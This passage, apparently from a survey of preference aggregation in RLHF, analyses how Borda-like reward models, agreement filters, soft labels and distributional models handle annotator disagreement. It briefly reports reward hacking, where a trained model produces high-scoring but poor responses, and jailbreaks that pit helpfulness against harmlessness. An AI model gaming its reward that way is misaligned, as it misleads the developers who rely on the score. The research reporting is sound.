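Annotators can gain from such a lie only if they know roughly what others prefer and care how the model turns out. Paid contractors who see random pairs may have neither the knowledge nor the motive, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot could have both. Asking people the same question twice wouldn't expose the lie, because someone who always ranks B last for strategic reasons is as consistent as someone who sincerely dislikes it.

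### Broad acceptability or blandness

B's victory can be defended because no one ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes and to lower the rank of polarising responses. That is a reasonable goal for a system that gives everyone the same answer.

Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a poem, and A is daring, B is competent and C is dull. A, which 60 people love and 40 dislike, loses to B, which most people merely find better than C.

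Comparisons can't show which description fits. The 60 annotators who put B second may think it almost as good as A or barely better than C, and they would make the same choices either way. In the defence of Borda, a low rank counts as a strong objection, but a ranking doesn't record how strongly anyone objects.

### Lost intensity

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. Students who need the grant may then never hear about it.

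Suppose 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance, with a utility of −1 compared with not seeing it, and 20% need it, with a utility of +10. The average favours showing it:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

If each user picks the option they prefer, 80% of the labels favour hiding the information. The reward model matches that share by scoring "hide" above "show" by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. It would learn the same gap whether the information was worth +1 or +1,000 to the students who need it.

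Collecting more comparisons of this kind can't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for any method that turns unlimited comparisons into fixed scores, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly. Their proof uses two populations that give identical labels. Applied to the grant information, it looks like this:

| | Utility of showing it, for half the users | For the other half | Average | Share preferring to see it |
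|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Second population | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average, it is better to show the information in the first population and worse to show it in the second. Both populations produce the same comparisons, so a method must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

The learned order can differ from the order of average utility even when the majority vote on every pair agrees with average utility. Suppose the 60 annotators in the running example value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2, while the other 40 value A at 0, B at 3 and C at 2. The averages are 6, 3 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. The reward model still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a nearly identical case in one of their proofs.

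They also give a condition under which the two orders always match. Each person's utility for a response, minus the average utility for that response, must be independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response. The differences between these amounts must also be spread around zero, as they are with normal or uniform noise. The grant example violates the condition because people's utilities vary widely for showing the information and not at all for hiding it.

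Independence is a strong requirement if disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Someone who likes one short answer more than average will probably like other short answers more than average too, which makes their leftover amounts related. Independence fits random misjudgement better than settled tastes or values.

Numerical ratings would preserve the intensity of people's preferences. A model fitted to people's utilities by least squares learns the average utility of each response. But this works only if people can report their utilities and use the scale in the same way, and the contradictory ratings in PRISM show how unreliable such reports can be. The response with the highest average utility is also not always the best choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose distributional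 reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response, to detect such conflicts.

### Two comparisons from each annotator

A second answer from the same person can reveal whether a population contains separate camps. Suppose each annotator compares A with B and then A with C. In the running example, 60% choose A both times and 40% reject it both times. Now imagine 100 identical, undecided annotators, each of whom picks A with a probability of 60% in each comparison, independently. Pooled labels for these two pairs look the same in both populations, but the paired answers don't:

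| | A chosen twice | A chosen once | A never chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps of 60 and 40 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Identical undecided annotators | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results that assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses can produce exactly the same data as one split into halves with strong, opposite preferences. A developer can recover the full mix of preference types from two comparisons per person, under mild further conditions.

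Knowing the mix of preferences lets a developer pursue goals other than the highest average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving some people badly off would choose the first. To do that, the developer needs to know that the second response divides people.

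Many datasets already contain several answers from each annotator, including the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected. The standard loss doesn't use this information, because it treats all pairs as if they came from one annotator.

### Which responses are in the pool

B comes first in the running example only because C is included. If the developer compares just A and B, A wins with 60% of the votes. Adding C raises B above A because B always beats C, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

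Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If we add three close paraphrases of A and annotators split evenly between the four versions, A's Borda score becomes 0.54 and B's becomes 0.52, so A is first again. Language models make this problem likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. The scores then depend partly on how often each answer appears in the training data, which may have nothing to do with what people prefer.

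Halpern and colleagues summarise a correction for near-duplicate responses that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang developed in 2025. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other candidate, so A and three paraphrases of it would split the weight A would have alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-duplicates then barely changes the scores, provided that similar responses win similar shares of the votes. The developer still has to choose how to measure closeness, which can be contentious. Two replies that differ only in the word "not" may be close by one measure even though a reader would see their meanings as opposite.

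### When the reward model overrules everyone

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently. It uses shared parameters so that it can score responses it has never seen, and raising one score therefore changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which the Borda rule never does.

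They study linear reward models, which describe each response by a fixed list of features and score it by a weighted sum. Their construction can be made concrete with two features, detail and warmth, and a 60/40 split between annotators:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60 (detail + 4 × warmth) | Value to the 40 (−detail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
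| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

There are also near-copies of X and Y, each with 0.01 less detail than the original. Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, the 60 because it is slightly warmer and the 40 because it is slightly less detailed. But most of the loss comes from the large differences between X, Y and Z, and the model fits those best with a weight of about 0.27 on detail and 0.01 on warmth. Z′ has less detail than Z, so the model scores it about 0.003 lower.

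Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward model can go against a unanimous preference when trained with any loss from a broad family that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. The same is true of any linear rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each comparison, and not the size of the majority. The researchers design an alternative that never contradicts a unanimous preference. It fills each place in the ranking with the response that beats the most rivals, among those that some choice of weights could put there.

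The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. In the example, the model reverses the order of two almost identical responses by a tiny margin, which users might never notice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They also treat the features as fixed, whereas developers often train the whole reward model. However, Halpern and colleagues report that later work showed the failure can also occur in richer models.

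### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Majority preferences can form a cycle, as with the three annotators whose rankings gave every response the same score. When the number of people holding each ranking differs, the scores no longer tie. Suppose 40 people rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B. Then 65 prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A.

A single score can't reproduce a cycle of majority preferences, so it must contradict at least one majority. The Borda scores are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C, so the reward model ranks B over A over C. That order contradicts both the 65 people who prefer A to B and the 60 who prefer C to A. Ranking A over B over C would contradict only the majority who prefer C to A.

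Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, replaces the single score with a model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Two language models then compete to produce the response that people prefer. The goal is a language model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate this by training the model against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

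Without that penalty, the solution for one prompt is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. In the cycle above, the model should give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. An opponent that always gives A then loses to C by 20 points 30% of the time and beats B by 30 points 20% of the time, so its average margin is zero. The same is true of an opponent that always gives B or C.

Nash learning doesn't protect minorities in general. In the running example, A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so Nash learning gives A every time. The 40 people who rank A last always get their least favourite response. Nash learning mixes responses only when the majorities conflict.

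### How much average utility can be lost

Comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average utility, so it matters how far below the best a method can fall. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the best achievable average utility.

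The bounds below assume unlimited comparisons, a single prompt, and utilities between 0 and 1 for each person. They also assume that people sometimes choose the response they like less. A person chooses y over z with probability σ(η × [u(y) − u(z)]), where u is that person's utility and η measures how reliably people choose the response they like more. With η = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

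No method can guarantee a distortion below this value if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses:

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

At η = 5, that is about 2.5. To see why, suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority picks the special response almost every time, but the majority rejects it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. The special response therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but no one could tell from the data which response is special.

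| Method | Distortion without a penalty for leaving the starting model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most on the order of η² | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |

The entries are approximations for large η. At η = 5, the exact formulas guarantee at least 39% of the best achievable average for Nash learning and at least 16% for RLHF without the penalty. Either method may do much better on ordinary data.

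The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses being compared and those the starting model tends to produce. In the construction, most comparisons pit other responses against a popular one that the starting model almost never produces. Most people find a second response slightly useful, while a tiny minority loves a third that everyone else finds useless. With the right numbers, the third response beats the popular one slightly more often than the second does, so it gets a higher score than the second. The penalty prevents the language model from moving to the popular response, and the model settles on the third, which is useless to nearly everyone. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting model, which would rule out this construction. They show that the loss has no upper limit if the developer can also choose which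 responses to pair, instead of drawing each one independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues, contests the pessimistic reading of these bounds. The guarantees also depend on η, which is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing people's utilities.

When η is close to zero, people choose almost at random, but they waver less the more they care, so unlimited comparisons reveal average utility almost perfectly. As η grows large, everyone becomes decisive and the comparisons contain almost no information about how strongly people care. In this model, an annotator who sometimes gives a different answer to the same question provides evidence about how much the choice matters, and a developer who removes that annotator when filtering labels for agreement or consistency loses that evidence.

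## Training experiments that discard, weight or keep disagreement

The algebra shows that preprocessing can change what a reward model learns even when nobody's opinion changes. Training experiments test how large this effect is with real labels. Ideally, researchers process one set of judgements in several ways and train the same model on each version. But a rule that discards disagreement usually discards data too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

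The rules differ in how much dissent they leave in the labels. Suppose 83% of people prefer one response in every pair, 17% prefer the other, and three annotators judge each pair:

| Rule | Pairs kept | Labels favouring the less popular response |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label, or use soft labels | 100% | 17% |
| Majority label | 100% | 7.7% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 58% | 0.9% |

Keeping only the unanimous pairs removes almost all of the 17%, whether they are mistakes or the settled views of a minority.

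### Keeping only agreed pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested filters based on annotator agreement on OpenAI's summarisation data, where some comparisons have many votes. Twenty-two annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a US road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

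The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: the comparisons with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a selection reflecting the range of agreement in the full data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set with the usual loss and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons drawn at random. The set selected to reflect the range of agreement produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst.

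Gooding and Mansoor argue that annotators mostly agree when one response is plainly better, so a model trained on agreed pairs learns only obvious distinctions. That is plausible, but the test comparisons also have mixed levels of agreement, which favours a mixed training set. The random sample was mixed too, yet it did worse than the set built to include a range of agreement, so something else, such as the number of votes behind each label, may have contributed.

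The choice of training set also affected which qualities the reward model rewarded. The researchers compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of a separate collection of news summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
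|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The most accurate model was much worse at tracking factual consistency than the one trained on agreed pairs. Agreement may be a useful filter for facts but a poor one for judging which content matters. However, the model trained on the random set did nearly as well on facts without any filter, which complicates that interpretation.

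### Majority labels and soft labels

A majority label treats a three-to-one vote as if it were unanimous, whereas a soft label keeps the 75%.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using Bradley-Terry reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 models. They tested each model on RewardBench and PPE-P, two public benchmarks for reward models. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter version trained on two datasets of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

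| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier, soft labels | Brier, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels gave better probabilities in three of the four comparisons, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. On PPE-P, the majority-label model trained on MultiPref picked the right response more than half the time, but its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% guess because it was too confident when it was wrong.

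Overconfidence could matter more in the next stage of training, which rewards the language model for high-scoring responses. Fang and colleagues found that a language model trained against the majority-label reward model soon got worse. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce responses that score highly without being good. They do not report the same rapid decline with soft labels. However, they measured the quality of the responses with another reward model, so the test doesn't show whether people would have noticed the decline.

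The reward-model experiments in *Diverging Preferences* suggest that keeping every label makes a model less confident without changing its accuracy much. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with each annotator's label as a separate example, which has the same effect as soft labels. Accuracy fell slightly when they kept every label, from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average probability the model gave to the response it scored higher fell from 0.66 to 0.58. It also fell, from 0.79 to 0.67, on pairs where nobody had opposed the majority's choice, although the labels for those pairs gave no reason for lower confidence.

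Soft labels made little difference to accuracy in a related test on hate speech. For *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts that three annotators each marked as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that developers often use for classification. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

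| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hateful/offensive boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can recover what majority voting discards, and that developers should instead change how they collect labels. They recommend rating harm on a graded scale and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target.

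That conclusion is too strong for the test. Accuracy is measured against one label per post, which is apparently the majority's when annotators disagree. A model that correctly predicted a two-to-one split would get no credit for predicting the third annotator's label. Averaging 106 outputs also pools the annotators again, as the researchers acknowledge. The improvement in confidence is more informative, because the models with access to individual labels were less confident on posts they got wrong.

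These models classify posts, so the results may not carry over to reward models. Muhumuza and colleagues only hypothesize that they do.

### Margins set by agreement

A developer can also ask the reward model for a wider gap on pairs where people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, did this by subtracting a margin m inside the usual loss:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

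If k of n judges prefer the first response, the margin is:

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.69 for a unanimous pair and 0.31 for an evenly split one, so training pushes harder to widen the gap on the unanimous pair.

Collecting several human judgements for every pair would have cost too much, so the researchers generated ten judgements per pair with Llama 3 70B, allowing some randomness in its output. The disagreement in the formula is therefore one model's prediction of how people would differ. The original human label still determines which response counts as chosen.

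To test the method, the researchers had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. They averaged the estimates and measured their correlation with the reward model's predictions. For the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.572 without the margin to 0.626 with it. For the 44 with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799.

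The improvement appears where the researchers hoped it would, but the sample is small. With 106 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.572 runs from about 0.43 to 0.69. Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that interval suggests, but probably still not conclusive. The biggest gain, from 0.472 to 0.658 on prompts from PRISM, is based on 25 pairs.

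The formula also has two awkward consequences. When m is 0, the loss returns to its ordinary form, which still pushes the chosen response above the rejected one. A contested pair with one human label therefore trains the model to prefer that annotator's choice, though less strongly than an agreed pair would. The margin also doesn't depend on which response the judges preferred. If all ten synthetic judgements contradict the human label, m is 1 and training pushes hardest towards a choice that may be a mistake or a rare opinion.

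### Predicting a spread of scores

Soft labels and margins both represent disagreement as the gap between two scores, which can be the same for an indifferent group and a sharply divided one. Distributional reward models are meant to distinguish these groups by also predicting how widely people's scores for each response vary.

In one version of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a mean score μ and a spread σ, and assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The loss is:

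loss = − average of log Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(σ²_chosen + σ²_rejected))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the chosen response leads by one point and both spreads are 1, the model predicts that 76% of people prefer it. If both spreads are 3, the prediction for the same lead falls to 59%.

To detect hidden context across a whole dataset, they calculate the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

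r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

They tested this on Anthropic's data, where annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction an annotator followed. r² was 0.89 and 0.77 for the two models trained on only one type of judgement, but 0.53 for a model trained on both, so almost half the variation in that model came from the spread around each response's mean.

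The hidden context in this experiment is the instruction, so the result shows that a spread of scores can be used to detect a conflict between two sets of guidelines, even if every annotator shares the same values. It doesn't show whether the method can detect disagreement between people who follow the same guidelines.

Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that a reward model preferred the jailbroken response much less often when it marked down responses with uncertain scores.

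Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can detect disagreement between annotators. Ordinary models scored one response above the other almost as decisively on contested pairs of responses as on agreed ones, even when they were trained on every label. For example, one HelpSteer2 model was trained on combined labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. On pairs where annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, wider than on contested pairs in general.

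In principle, training on every label should bring the scores together when annotators split evenly on a pair. But the researchers measured the gaps between scores on 500 pairs from each dataset that the models had not seen in training, so the models had to infer from the text alone that people would disagree.

They then built a distributional reward model that uses the strength of each preference. It predicts a normal distribution for the difference between two responses' scores. A difference of less than 0.5 points counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training moves the predicted share of each label toward the share of annotators who chose it.

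A divided group differs from an indifferent one in having strong preferences on both sides. If response A leads response B by 0.5 points on average and the spread of the difference is 1, the model predicts that 16% of annotators will significantly prefer A and 2% will significantly prefer B. With a spread of 3, those shares become 37% and 25%.

The researchers compared models using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more likely to divide people than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

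| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

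The best distributional models beat the Bradley-Terry models by about 0.16 on both datasets. On HelpSteer2, that gain came from a model that predicts the share of annotators who will give each score from 1 to 5, which slightly reduces accuracy. The Bradley-Terry models scored slightly below 0.5, so a small gap, if anything, indicated agreement.

An AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 is still low. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the model ranks them in the wrong order more than a third of the time, so a developer who used it to remove contested pairs would also remove many agreed ones.

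Predicted disagreement may be more useful for finding the most extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive their predicted scores were. Among the top 50, they found 21 where models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 with an unclear task. They did not check lower-ranked prompts, so it is unknown how much more common such cases were at the top.

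### A spread with no fixed scale

Fang and colleagues point out that ordinary preference pairs can't determine a unique mean and spread for each response, a problem called non-identifiability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model predicts a 76% preference for the first response. It makes the same prediction if the means are 10 and 0 and both spreads are 10. No amount of preference data can show which description is right, because multiplying every mean and spread by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged.

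That change doesn't affect the r² measure, because the multiplier cancels. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could also differ between prompts without affecting any prediction. The labels alone therefore don't determine whether a spread of 2 on one prompt represents more disagreement than a spread of 1 on another. The network's shared parameters limit how much the scale can vary between prompts, but don't guarantee that it stays fixed.

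Zhang and colleagues' graded labels reduce the problem, because fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 points give the scores a scale. That may be one reason their model did better than the same kind of model trained with the 2023 loss.

Fang and colleagues propose a different solution. They add two yes-or-no questions about each response on its own, asking whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Write q₁ and q₂ for the shares of people who would say yes, and z₁ and z₂ for the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to those shares. The spread s and mean r are then:

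s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

If the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", a response that 80% of people find acceptable and 30% find good has a mean of 0.62 and a spread of 0.73. A response that 65% find acceptable and 45% find good has a mean of 0.75, not much higher, but a spread of 1.96. More people find the second response unacceptable, and more also find it good.

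Reward models that used the two questions, which the researchers call anchors, did better in most of their tests. After training on MultiPref, the best version scored 82.1% on RewardBench, versus 73.2% for a model that learned means and spreads without anchors. Scores were less consistent on PPE-P, where a version trained on MultiPref with anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of the simple model with soft labels.

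The experiments don't show that the learned spread measures disagreement between people, because no people answered the two questions. Instead, the researchers scored each response with another reward model or a language model judge, then used fixed cut-offs to convert the score into two answers. Each response therefore has one pair of answers from one source, but the mathematics requires the shares q₁ and q₂ from a population. The spread could reflect how hard the judge is to predict. The extra labels also gave the model information about quality that the models it was compared with didn't receive, which could explain its higher accuracy even if it doesn't represent disagreement any better.

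The proof would apply more directly if developers asked several annotators the same two questions. Developers would also get acceptability judgements like those Chua and colleagues collected in Malaysia, which a forced choice leaves out.

### Five ways of handling the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement and trained models on feedback from single demographic groups. The 1,095 annotators, recruited from the US and Germany, each rated five responses on five qualities (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), for a total of 27,375 ratings.

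The annotators rated one response at a time on a five-point scale. The prompts were all about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. To vary the responses, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. On average, three annotators rated each of the 1,761 responses.

#### Models trained on one group's feedback

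Ali and colleagues report that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, Black annotators' odds of giving a higher rating were 44% above white annotators', and conservatives' odds were about 27% above liberals'. These differences in odds correspond to smaller differences in the share of annotators. If 40% of women called a response toxic, the odds imply that about 35% of men would. If 40% of white annotators called a response emotionally aware, about 49% of Black annotators would.

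The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. In each training pair, the chosen response was the one with the better rating. They gave the groups in each comparison the same number of ratings, so the amount of data doesn't explain the results:

| Comparison | Quality measured, from 0 to 1 | Difference between the models |
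|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback, compared with men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' feedback, compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White annotators' feedback, compared with Black annotators' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences are small but statistically significant, and they support the view that a model learns something particular to the people who supplied its feedback. But two women, or two conservatives, often disagreed about toxicity (alpha within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44), so the differences don't show that each group has one shared standard.

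The cause of the differences is also not obvious. Training uses only which of two responses was rated higher, so a group that simply rated everything lower would not change what the model learns. The groups must have either ordered some responses differently or rated different samples, since each annotator saw five responses chosen at random.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models. If it rates emotional awareness more as white liberals do, models trained on their feedback will score higher even if other people don't find them more emotionally aware. The result therefore shows that the models differ, but not which group's feedback produced the better model.

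#### Whether keeping disagreement reduced toxicity

For the disagreement experiment, Ali and colleagues processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the same seven models on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change from the untrained models. The counts of available labels are the total number of toxicity ratings (5,475), the number of rated responses (1,761), and an estimate for full consensus based on disagreement over about 85% of responses.

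| Rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one annotator's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating produced a 53% larger reduction than majority voting (0.242 versus 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a safety signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

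The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because keeping every rating also provides about three times as many labels. The researchers equalised the amount of data between demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so here. Full consensus did worst, but it left so few examples that it might have done badly even if disagreement were pure noise.

Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both keep one label for each of the same 1,761 responses. Averaging reduced toxicity about 45% more than majority voting did, and nearly as much as keeping every rating. But averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three ratings of 3 do. The benefit therefore seems to come from using all the ratings rather than from preserving minority views as such.

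Majority voting is also unusually weak in this setup. When three people use a five-point scale, they often choose three different numbers, and the researchers then pick one at random. That may be why majority voting did barely better than keeping one annotator's rating. Three annotators choosing between two options always produce a majority, so the 53% may not apply to ordinary preference pairs.

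Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores for toxicity and emotional awareness on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time on average. That supports using the scores as a rough measure, but they apply one definition of toxicity to everyone. To learn whether the models had picked up minority perspectives, the researchers would have needed to ask the outvoted annotators.

Two further experiments used the same ratings. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two options and dropped neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. DPO also did better than group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a response for scoring higher than others the model wrote to the same prompt. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO and 0.020 with GRPO.

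In the same tests, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings. Both kinds of training may mostly have taught uncensored models to be more polite, which few annotators would oppose. If so, the experiment is little help in understanding prompts where people want opposite things.

### When a filter removes error and when it removes a viewpoint

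Filtering training data by annotator agreement removes errors on questions where careful annotators would reach the same answer and the dissenters have made a mistake. One such question is whether a summary misstates a post.

When the same people consistently dissent on the same kinds of prompt, the filter removes their viewpoint along with examples of the subject they disagree about. Suppose nobody dissents on half the prompts and 34% of people dissent on the other half, for an average of 17%. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which three annotators agree, contested prompts fall from half of the data to about a quarter. The reward model must still score responses to contested prompts, and it will rely mainly on what it learned from the uncontested ones.

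Filtering out disagreement often removes close comparisons between similar responses. Dropping those pairs may not exclude anyone's views, but Gooding and Mansoor suggest that it leaves the reward model less able to make fine distinctions.

Small panels can't separate these cases. Three annotators will be unanimous 25% of the time when people are evenly divided, and will split 27% of the time when 90% of people agree. Muhumuza and colleagues accept this limit in HateXplain, where a two-to-one vote could mean that one annotator misread the post.

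They looked for other evidence in the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. At the boundary between hateful and offensive, annotators who disagreed had highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.568 for annotators who agreed. This counts against the idea that the dissenters had missed the relevant part of the post. But in a short post with one obvious slur, even a careless annotator would probably highlight it, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

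If developers showed annotators some items twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, they could remove labels that annotators themselves contradict and keep those that only differ from other people's. When each pair has a single label, as most did in OpenAI's summarisation project, developers have no measured agreement to filter by and must predict it. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the best predictors in these experiments correctly identify which is which less than two-thirds of the time.

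## Studies of who the annotators are and what shapes their labels

No way of processing labels can recover the views of people the developer never hired. Whether pooled feedback represents a crowd depends on who the annotators are and whether they give their own views or their employer's.

### Who supplies the labels

About 40 contractors supplied the judgements used to train InstructGPT, the instruction-following models that OpenAI released in 2022. They ranked responses to about 33,000 training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with it. To save money, they had only one person judge most comparisons.

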